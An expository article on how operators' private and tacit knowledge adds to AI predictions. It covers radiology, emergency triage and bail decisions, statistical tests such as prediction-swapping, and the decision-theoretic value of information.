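# How Operators' Tacit Knowledge Enters AI-Assisted Decisions

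## What operators know that an AI system does not

Many organisations use AI systems that estimate a probability or recommend an action, while a person, the operator, makes or helps make the decision. Operators include radiologists reading scans and buyers ordering stock with the help of a forecast. They often hold private information, meaning anything relevant to the case that the model lacks. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which the operator uses but cannot fully put into words. Much of the rest is plain fact that nobody entered into the system. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have each described part of this knowledge, and decision theory offers a way to work out how it affects a choice.

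A chest X-ray may show an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely answer, and a persistent cough would support it. If the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. The radiologist may learn whether the patient has a cough from the treating doctor's notes. CheXpert, the AI system in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and takes no information about the patient except the X-ray.

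The cough is contextual knowledge, a fact about the case or its setting that is missing from the model's inputs. Radiologists use many such facts. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) points out that recent intubation or anaesthesia inclines a radiologist towards atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and a history of fever towards pneumonia. Early comparisons of AI with radiologists left this knowledge out. In *CheXNet* (2017), which reported "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia, neither the model nor the radiologists could use the patient's history. The paper lists this as a limitation because radiologists do worse without the history.

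Suppose next that the doctor at the bedside thinks this patient looks much sicker than a pneumonia of that size would explain. This is situational knowledge, a reading of what is happening now, including signs that the usual pattern does not hold. Yuan (2026) argues in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* that experts perceive such weak signals before any formal indicator moves. The argument is conceptual, and the paper proposes future systems but offers no measurements.

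Value knowledge concerns how good or bad each outcome would be for the people affected. An invasive test that a fit patient gets over in a day may be dangerous for a frail one, and a doctor who knows the patient may also know which risk the patient would rather take. *The More You See, the More Confusion* describes two people whose pneumonia looked like cancer on a scan. The first patient did not respond to an antibiotic, the patch on the scan grew over two months, and the doctors went on to invasive procedures that did harm. The second patient's doctors recognised the pattern and prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared. Two cases prove little, but the first is a warning that private information can make the wrong diagnosis seem more likely, as the failed antibiotic and the growing patch did.

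### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who starts in *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He gives the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he observes that cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a quite wrong theory of it. He explains that people attend to a whole by relying on its parts. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscle movements. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on features that she could not list. She is aware of the features only through what they contribute to the face, and if she inspects them one by one she loses sight of the face as a whole, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

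Medicine is one of Polanyi's main examples. A textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside by practicing under a teacher. Laboratory work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary around 1950 gave his general claim some support. They showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but picked the wrong ones when the experimenters asked which they were.

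The experimenters knew which syllables they had used. So "cannot tell" describes the person who has the knowledge, and someone else may still be able to identify the cues. Polanyi accepts this. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but learning those acts separately is not enough to acquire the skill.

The sociologist Harry Collins finds Polanyi's account needlessly mysterious. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what keeps people from explaining it. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, is held in the body and brain, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that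 society. A master baker has some of each. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge, which Collins sees no way to make explicit "as far as we can foresee". He wrote this before large language models, which absorb much of a society's usage from its texts, so the claim is less certain now.

Under this classification, a cough that the treating doctor forgot to mention is relational knowledge. Such omissions are fairly common. The notes a radiologist receives may name only the main symptom or give no clinical information.

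In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the ground that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a machine is standing idle. Either could state the fact in a sentence, but such facts are scattered over thousands of people and go out of date quickly. Statistics leave them out, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the difference may be what matters to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the wider economy from prices.

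An operator with an AI system is in a similar position. The model condenses a large number of past cases, and the operator knows something about the current one. Hayek also included knowledge of what people value, writing of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

### Unrecorded facts and unsayable skills

Knowing that a steamer is half empty clearly differs in theory from knowing how to ride a bicycle, but the two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart at work. Collins remarks that relational tacit knowledge seems just like the other kinds until somebody spells it out, and that the kinds mostly occur together. A manager who sees an experienced caseworker outperform the model can't tell from that alone whether she has a trained eye or has information the model lacks, perhaps from telephoning the school.

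Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists diagnosed better when they had the clinical history. This is good evidence that the history is useful, but it isn't evidence of tacit knowledge, because the history consisted of doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results that were already recorded. The model lacks such material largely for administrative reasons. Under American privacy law, a person must review text records by hand before their release, which makes large training sets hard to build.

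*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) tested how well discharge summaries from patients' earlier hospital stays could predict the findings of a later chest X-ray. The classifiers were trained on the summaries and did not see the image. Their predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.58 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) to 0.76 for lung lesions. Pneumonia scored near the bottom, at 0.59, which is unsurprising for an acute illness because its symptoms may begin after the summaries were written.

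Wang and colleagues then paired X-rays with and without each condition so that, judging by the earlier notes, both patients in a pair were about equally likely to have it. For every condition, image models did worse on these pairs than on the ordinary test set. The models had probably been inferring part of the patient's history from the image, even though they did not receive it as an input. If so, some of their apparent skill came from information that a clinician with the notes already had.

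The tacit part of a radiologist's skill has been easier to reproduce in a model than knowledge of the cough. CheXpert learned to detect opacities from labelled images, without anyone explaining how to see one, and an earlier version of the system matched or beat board-certified radiologists on five conditions. Polanyi's claim is therefore not a list of things machines cannot do, because a model may be able to learn from examples what no expert can state. It can still lack a fact that anyone could state, such as the cough, if no one collects it.

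Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to keep codifying local knowledge that used to be tacit and inseparable from its owner, and they think this reopens Hayek's argument. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that a firm's headquarters could then use local knowledge without leaving the decision to local people. Whether that happens in a given firm depends on what kind of knowledge its operators have. A new field on a form can capture an observation such as a cough, but replacing an operator's trained eye takes thousands of labelled examples.

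### When a trained sense deserves trust

Operators' hunches can also be wrong. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders and others who decide well at speed, published a joint paper in 2009. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the cues the expert can perceive to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had prolonged practice in it, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn from. Chess players meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead fail the first, however long they practise. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right, because people also feel sure of themselves where there is nothing regular to learn.

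Radiology meets this test less well than its prestige suggests. The environment is regular, since diseases leave marks on images, but the feedback is patchy. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive diagnostic test. Where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended, so a radiologist who wrongly calls an image clear may never learn of the mistake.

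The two conditions apply only to trained senses. Reporting that a patient has no cough requires accurate observation, but years of practice add little.

### Teams and complementarity

Researchers often call an operator and an AI system a human-AI team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, which deals mainly with military uses, defines such a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that "teammate" implies more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms like "supertool" or "appliance", which make it clearer that the machine serves the person's goals and the person stays in control. The National Academies committee replied that team members need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals, and need not have equal authority. The committee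 considers interdependence the mark of a team, so a soldier who relies on a map does not form a team with it.

The term "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types, and they doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building, and in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. They had already excluded 111 papers that used the phrase for the performance of any system with a human and an AI and didn't describe the set-up further. A result about "human-AI teams" means little unless the reader knows who saw which information and who made the decision, and the label adds nothing to those details.

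Complementarity is a narrower idea and easier to check. It means that the operator and AI together do better than either would alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this synergy and looks for it in seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's output, and then made a final decision. This order records the clinician's own judgement before the AI can influence it.

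The National Academies committee thought that a human-AI team would not outperform its members unless people could predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its input and control it in time. Arguably, the operator also needs to have something to contribute, and to still contribute it after seeing the AI's advice. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an experiment with radiologists, found that they engaged less with the clinical history once they could see the AI's prediction.

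### A model of the decision

The X-ray case is small enough to write down, and Agarwal and colleagues use a model of this form. Let ω be the unknown state, with ω = 1 if the patient has cancer and ω = 0 if the patch is only pneumonia. A is the model signal, the output of the AI system. H is the operator signal: everything the operator observes that bears on ω, apart from A. It may include the missing cough, the operator's own reading of the image and an uneasy feeling about the patient. Bayes' rule gives the odds of cancer in the light of both signals:

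P(ω=1 | A, H) / P(ω=0 | A, H) = [P(ω=1 | A) / P(ω=0 | A)] × [P(H | ω=1, A) / P(H | ω=0, A)]

The first bracket is the odds of cancer versus pneumonia given only the AI's output. The second is how many times as likely the operator's observation is with cancer as with pneumonia, among cases with the same AI output.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the AI's output puts the chance of cancer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that among patients with that output, 80% of those with pneumonia have a cough and 40% of those with cancer do. The absence of a cough is then three times as likely with cancer as with pneumonia (60% against 20%), so it raises the odds of cancer to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. If the patient had a cough, the odds would instead fall to 1 to 8, a chance of about 11%.

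The "given A" in the second bracket is easy to overlook. The operator and the AI often use the same image, and the AI's output may already reflect some of the patient's background, as the paired X-rays of Wang and colleagues suggest. Treating H as entirely new evidence then counts part of it twice.

The best action depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability of cancer. Suppose the operator can either investigate for cancer or treat the pneumonia and wait. A correct choice has a loss of 0, a needless investigation a loss of 1 and a missed cancer a loss of 3. If the probability of cancer is p, investigating has an expected loss of 1 − p and waiting has an expected loss of 3p, so the better action depends on whether p exceeds a threshold set by the two losses. At the AI's 20%, waiting is better (0.6 against 0.8). The missing cough raises the probability to 43%, which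 makes investigating better (0.57 against 1.29). But if the patient is so frail that a needless investigation would be as bad as a missed cancer, its loss rises to 3 and waiting is better again (1.29 against 1.71), even though the probability is still 43%. Contextual and situational knowledge change the probabilities, and value knowledge changes the losses.

An extra signal can make real operators' decisions worse on average, though it would never do so for an operator who updated by Bayes' rule with correct beliefs. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

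The mathematics is the same whether H is a cough or a hunch. All that counts is how the signal varies with the state, which makes the model widely usable and also means that a good fit to the data cannot show that operators' knowledge is tacit. The difference returns when one asks how the knowledge gets into the decision, because some routes require words and others do not:

- Combining in the head. The operator sees A, weighs it against H and decides. Nothing needs saying.
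- Overriding. The system recommends an action on the strength of A, and the operator lets it stand or changes it. H leaves a trace only where it was strong enough to change the action.
- Reporting a verdict. The operator gives a diagnosis or a probability, and an algorithm combines it with A. A hunch can travel this way, since the operator need not explain it.
- Exchanging information. The operator tells the system that the patient has no cough, or answers a question from it, and the system revises its estimate. This works only for what the operator can say.
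- Setting the payoffs. The operator supplies the losses and leaves the probabilities alone.
- Capture in advance. Developers build the expert's knowledge into the model before the case arrives, from interviews, rules or labelled examples, so that what would have been part of H is already in A.

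## Testing whether operators know something the model does not

None of these routes helps unless operators have relevant information that the model lacks. An organisation can't assume they do, because experts have a poor record against even simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The formulas did at least as well in practically every study. The clinicians always had the data that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

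Meehl accepted that facts outside a formula can be useful. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, a sensible person would drop the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula has no term for them, but this one makes the trip very unlikely.

Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had gone much further in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life will decide whether he does. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But a clinician can improve on the 80% only by knowing something about this delinquent that distinguishes those who reoffend from those who don't.

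Clinicians saw exceptions to a formula too often. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula's conclusions made more wrong changes than right ones. Most of what strikes an expert as exceptional about a case is much less decisive than a broken leg, Meehl's example of a fact that would justify overriding a formula's prediction that someone will go to the movies.

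### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

A hospital that finds its risk model more accurate than its doctors may infer that the doctors know nothing the model doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show with a small example why this is a mistake. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded features and U something only the expert can observe. The outcome and the expert's prediction Ŷ are

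Y = X + U + ε₁

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are random noise, and sign(X) is 1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. The expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is high or low. The model uses the exact value of X but does not have access to U.

Suppose Y is how ill a patient is, X is −5, −1, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and U is −1 or 1. For now there is no noise, so Y = X + U. The model predicts X, so it is always off by 1. The doctor is exactly right when X is −1 or 1 but off by 4 when it is −5 or 5, because she gives a very ill patient the same score as a slightly ill one. Her average squared error is 8, and the model's is 1. But anyone who has both X and her score can subtract sign(X) from the score to recover U, then predict the outcome perfectly. If she had ignored U, her error would have been 9, only slightly worse, but her score would have been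 of no use to the model.

| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 1 |
| Doctor who uses X and U | 8 |
| Doctor who uses only X | 9 |
| Model combined with the doctor who uses X and U | 0 |
| Model combined with the doctor who uses only X | 1 |

Rescaling her scores doesn't rescue the accuracy comparison. The best she could do is double them, which still leaves an error of 6.

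### Swapping predictions between similar cases

In practice nobody has a column of data for U. What researchers can check is whether the expert's prediction still helps to predict the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. If the expert adds nothing, Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. Alur and colleagues test this hypothesis in four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
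2. Measure how far the experts' predictions were from the outcomes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction the expert made for the other. Leave the outcomes where they are, and measure the error again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times and count how often the shuffled predictions fit the outcomes better than the real ones.

If the experts' predictions add no information beyond the record, swapping them between cases that look the same on record should not worsen the fit on average, and the real predictions are equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled versions. If the real predictions fit better than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the experts were probably telling those cases apart.

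Two of the made-up patients have X = 5. One has U = 1, so the outcome is 6 and the doctor's score is 2. The other has U = −1, so the outcome is 4 and the score is 0. The squared errors add up to 32, and swapping the two scores raises the total to 40. A doctor who used only X would have given both patients a score of 1, so swapping would change nothing.

This method requires good matches but no theory of how experts think. Using more pairs makes a real signal easier to detect, but the researcher then has to pair cases whose records differ, and the expert may have been responding to that difference. The test remains approximately valid if experts treat patients with similar records similarly. It isn't suited to images, which rarely have close matches.

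### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency room doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, and runs from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

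The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients who were admitted, and specificity is the share of the others who were sent home.

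| Rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made a smaller share of correct decisions than any of these rules. The comparison is rather unfair to them because they were admitting nearly everyone to avoid missing a dangerous bleed. But even the cautious cut-off at 1 sends more patients home safely and misses hardly any more dangerous bleeds.

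The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the fit worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because a swap matters only if the two patients differed in both the doctor's decision and what happened afterwards. In 42 of the 44 pairs that did differ in both, the doctor had admitted the right patient. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With only 100 pairs, the count was 5 to 1, which is not quite statistically significant.

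The doctors therefore used information that no algorithm could extract from those nine characteristics. But the test cannot show whether any of that information was tacit, because it does not distinguish a doctor's impression that someone looks gravely ill from a plain fact that the score omits. Alur and colleagues suggest, for example, that doctors may have asked whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score has no entry for them, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them either.

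### Cases that look alike to a model

The test can show that experts have information the model lacks, but not in which cases to rely on them. Examining each group of patients with identical characteristics separately doesn't work well. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine characteristics and got 669 groups, most with just a handful of people.

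Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups, whose members may differ on record but in ways that no available model can exploit. They start from a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A group S is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model f in it,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In words, the models' predictions hardly vary with the outcome inside the group. A model may know that everyone in the group is at high risk, but it can't say who is at higher risk than whom. If the expert's verdict does vary with the outcome there, it adds something. A straight line fitted to the expert's verdicts within the group then has a mean squared error lower than that of any model in the class, by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ | X in S)² − 2α.

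They tried this on 500 chest X-rays with eight leading models from a public competition. The condition was atelectasis, the collapsed lung described in the previous section, and the majority vote of five radiologists counted as the correct answer. Three other radiologists did about as well as the models overall. But all eight models marked 148 of the patients (29.6%) as having the condition. Within this group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who did not have it. They also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did, though each still did better in this group than every model on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error.

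These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so a symptom missing from the models' data, such as a cough, can't explain their advantage. They picked up something in the image that the models had not learned to detect, which makes this better evidence of a trained eye than the emergency-room result. A better model might still match them, and some of these eight models might have separated the 148 patients if they had given finer scores instead of a yes or no. The correct answers also came from radiologists looking at images, so the three radiologists may have matched those answers partly because they shared their colleagues' habits.

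For a second dataset, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. The model used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, and was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of human guessers. People's guesses still helped to predict success among groups that no small decision tree could tell apart using those features. The guessers could see the whole photograph, so they may have used details that were easy enough to describe but not among the 33 features.

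Operators' decisions can contain real information and still make little difference. The 2024 triage paper sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups that small decision trees could not divide further, and the doctors' decisions remained informative within them. But on 724 patients held back for testing, adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The doctors were more useful in some groups than in others. Among patients who did not need to stay, a policy that consulted doctors in only one of the seven groups, and automated 86% of decisions, cut admissions from 77.0% to 53.6%. It caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes, below the 99% expected under guidelines. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) also object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that better predictions may not change what anyone does.

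### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these tests require data on what happened to each person, but the operator's own decision often prevents anyone from collecting it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him.

A hypothetical judge sees 100 defendants with identical records and releases 60, of whom 6 (10%) miss their court date. Of the 40 she jailed, perhaps 16 would have failed to appear if she had noticed something troubling about them, but only about 4 if she jailed them on a whim. The data are the same in both cases. A model trained on the released defendants puts the risk at 10% for everyone with this record, but in the first case the true figure would be 22%. The swap test cannot distinguish the two cases, because a pair with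 one released and one jailed defendant has only one known outcome.

The emergency-room study largely avoids this problem, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure, and because the researchers could see whether patients who were sent home came back. Some risk of bias remains, since a patient at home can have an urgent procedure only by returning. Admission may therefore itself make a recorded adverse outcome more likely, which would make the doctors' judgment look better than it is.

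Statistical assumptions can make up for unobserved outcomes, but the convenient ones presuppose an answer to the question being tested. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who see more than the record and, for certain measures of error, derives only a range of possible values. To get a single value, it assumes that among defendants with the same record, whether the outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome would be. This amounts to assuming that the judge has no useful private information.

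### The bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided part of the problem by using data from New York City, where courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had an algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the algorithm with the stricter judge without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. A broader simulation, which had to fill in missing outcomes, suggested that an algorithm could cut crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

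The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, since they could see the defendant and hear the lawyers. To test whether this helped them, the researchers trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features. This "predicted judge" reproduces a judge's usual response to a given record and leaves out whatever else influenced her that day. The predicted judge outperformed the real judges, so whatever led them to depart from their usual practice, perhaps the defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse overall.

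This result is compatible with the emergency-room study, though the two seem to conflict. If the made-up doctor's scores also contained random noise with a variance of 3, her average squared error would rise from 8 to 11, making her less accurate than a "predicted doctor" who responds only to X and has an error of 9. Yet her scores would still contain U, and a model that gave them a suitably small weight could use them to reduce its error from 1 to 0.75. So the bail study is strong evidence against following judges' departures as they stand, but it doesn't settle whether those departures contained useful information. Judges may also have cared about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicted, such as violent crime.

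Some medical decisions have no equivalent of the lenient judge. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether she would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that models which perform about equally well on patients with known outcomes can make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), evaluates models on the latter group against experts' guesses of what would have happened. This may be the best available way to evaluate a model, but it can't test the experts because it takes their judgement as the standard.

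### When the operator's action changes the outcome

Many operators try to change the outcome, which makes their knowledge still harder to detect. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test to college advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers had software that flagged students at risk, and they also met with the students. After each meeting, they logged which of 20 listed interventions they had used. The researchers paired students with similar records and swapped their logged interventions to see whether the link between interventions and later results weakened.

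Five types of intervention passed the test. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, telling the student to make an appointment and discussing problems with her progress were each associated with lower grades. These five types made up 67% of all interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of interventions were "plausibly" targeted using knowledge the algorithm lacked.

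That figure is best read as an upper limit for these five types, since it counts every instance of them. The paper proves that data on records, actions and outcomes can never establish this kind of expertise. To count as expert, an intervention has to help the student, the adviser has to have chosen it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, and it has to help because of that choice. The data might look the same if the advice helped every student equally, or if it did nothing and the students who asked about schedules already meant to stay. Lower grades might mean that advisers did harm, or that they had spotted the students in trouble.

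Schechtman and colleagues therefore also read the advisers' notes. In a case like one they found, an adviser works out a schedule with classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition prevents her from walking far. Such notes show that advisers used private information, though it was information that could be written down, as it was here. The notes can't show how much of the statistical result this information explains. The researchers matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and test scores, so an adviser who merely looked up last term's marks could also have passed the test.

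## What the operator's extra knowledge is worth to a decision

Operators' extra information may hardly improve decisions, so an organisation that pays people to review a model's output needs to know how much that information is worth. In decision theory, its value is how much the expected loss falls when someone uses it as well as possible.

In the X-ray example, a needless investigation has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer has a loss of 3. The AI estimates a 20% chance of cancer, so the best action is to wait, with an expected loss of 0.60. Suppose the operator can find out whether the patient has a cough.

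| Finding | How likely | Chance of cancer | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 72% | 11% | Wait | 0.33 |
| No cough | 28% | 43% | Investigate | 0.57 |

The average loss is now 0.40, so knowing about the cough is worth 0.20, or a fifth of the harm of a needless investigation. A phone call to the ward is worth making if it takes less trouble than that. A perfect test would reduce the loss to zero and be worth 0.60, the most that any information about this patient's diagnosis could be worth.

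In general, if L(a, ω) is the loss from action a in state ω, the value of a signal S is

v(S) = min over a of E[L(a, ω)] − E[ min over a of E[L(a, ω) | S] ]

The first term is the expected loss of the best action chosen without the signal, and the second is the expected loss when the action can depend on the signal. The value is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless signal. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces several versions of the idea. Robert Schlaifer measured the value in money in 1959, and he and Howard Raiffa later measured it as a gain in expected utility. Ronald Howard, whose 1960s papers gave the subject much of its present form, measured it as the highest price a decision-maker should pay for the information.

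An operator who works with an AI system adds to what the system already provides, so the relevant quantity is the marginal value of her signal H given the AI's output A:

v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

The 0.20 is the value of knowing about the cough for patients whose AI output is 20%. The marginal value is the average of such figures over all the outputs the AI might give.

### Signals that are better for every decision

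These values depend on the losses, so one signal may be better than another for one decision and worse for the next. The statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that, for problems with two possible states, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of this equivalence that also covers signals with infinitely many possible values.

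Anyone who has both the AI's output and the operator's signal can ignore the signal and use the AI's output alone. Having both is therefore at least as good as having only the AI's output for every decision, provided the person uses them optimally.

Blackwell's theorem often does not rank the operator against the AI, because which one is better depends on the losses assigned to each kind of error. Suppose 20% of patients have cancer and the rest have pneumonia. A cautious radiologist flags 95% of the cancers but also 30% of the pneumonias, while a strict AI flags 70% of the cancers and only 1% of the pneumonias. If a missed cancer is three times as bad as a needless investigation, following the AI gives the lower expected loss (0.19 against 0.27). If it is ten times as bad, following the radiologist does (0.34 against 0.61).

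### Two weak signals can be valuable together

A signal that is worthless alone can have a large marginal value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 100 in every 100,000 people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent.

| Who flags the patient | Ill | Healthy | Chance of disease |
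|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor (or the AI), whatever the other finds | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Both | 49 | 10 | 83% |

A flag is 70 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. One flag raises the odds of illness from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 14, so illness is still unlikely. A second flag raises the odds to almost 5 to 1.

Suppose that treating a healthy person is as bad as missing an ill one, so that treatment makes sense only when the probability of illness is above 50%. A hospital with only the doctor would treat nobody, because acting on her flags would mean treating 999 healthy people to help 70 ill ones. It would miss all 100 cases, just as it would without her. A hospital with only the AI would also treat nobody. With both, the hospital can treat the 59 people who have two flags, and it makes 61 errors instead of 100. So the doctor's judgement has no value alone, but adding it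 to the AI's avoids 39 errors.

The benefit depends on the doctor and the AI making independent errors. If the AI also flagged half of the healthy people whom the doctor flagged, the group with two flags would contain about 500 healthy people, the chance of disease in it would be only 9%, and the hospital would again treat nobody. A doctor and an AI that look at the same image may well misread the same shadow. Amin and colleagues suppose instead that the doctor contributes bedside observations and the AI contributes patterns in historical data, which makes independent errors more plausible.

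They also prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is near zero when, for instance, an AI summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read. Testing the doctor or the AI alone is therefore a poor guide to what either would add to the other.

### Estimating the value from past decisions

Nobody can look up an operator's signal in a database, but her decisions are usually on record. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, assume that any information people use will show in how their decisions vary from case to case. Their method can estimate what operators add to a model as follows:

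1. Train a predictor of the outcome on the AI's output alone.
2. Train another predictor on the AI's output and the operator's decision.
3. Choose the best action for each case under each predictor, preferably on cases held back from training.
4. Score both sets of actions against what happened, and take the average difference.

This method estimates how much operators' extra information could improve the decisions, whereas the swap test of Alur and colleagues only detects whether they have any. It also corrects for consistent mistakes. If the patients a doctor labels "probably cancer" have cancer 30% of the time, the predictor learns to treat that label as a 30% chance. Like the swap test, the method cannot show whether the gain came from a hunch or a plain fact.

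However, the method assigns no value to knowledge that does not affect the decision. If a doctor suspects cancer but goes along with the AI, the record is the same as if she had suspected nothing. Organisations that want to use the method should therefore record her judgement before she sees the AI's output, preferably as a probability, which preserves more of what she knows than a yes or no.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend a similar comparison as a check for private information. If adding people's decisions to the model's recorded inputs raises the best achievable score, the people had information that those inputs lack. They also prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations can help only because real people do not extract all the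 information from what they see.

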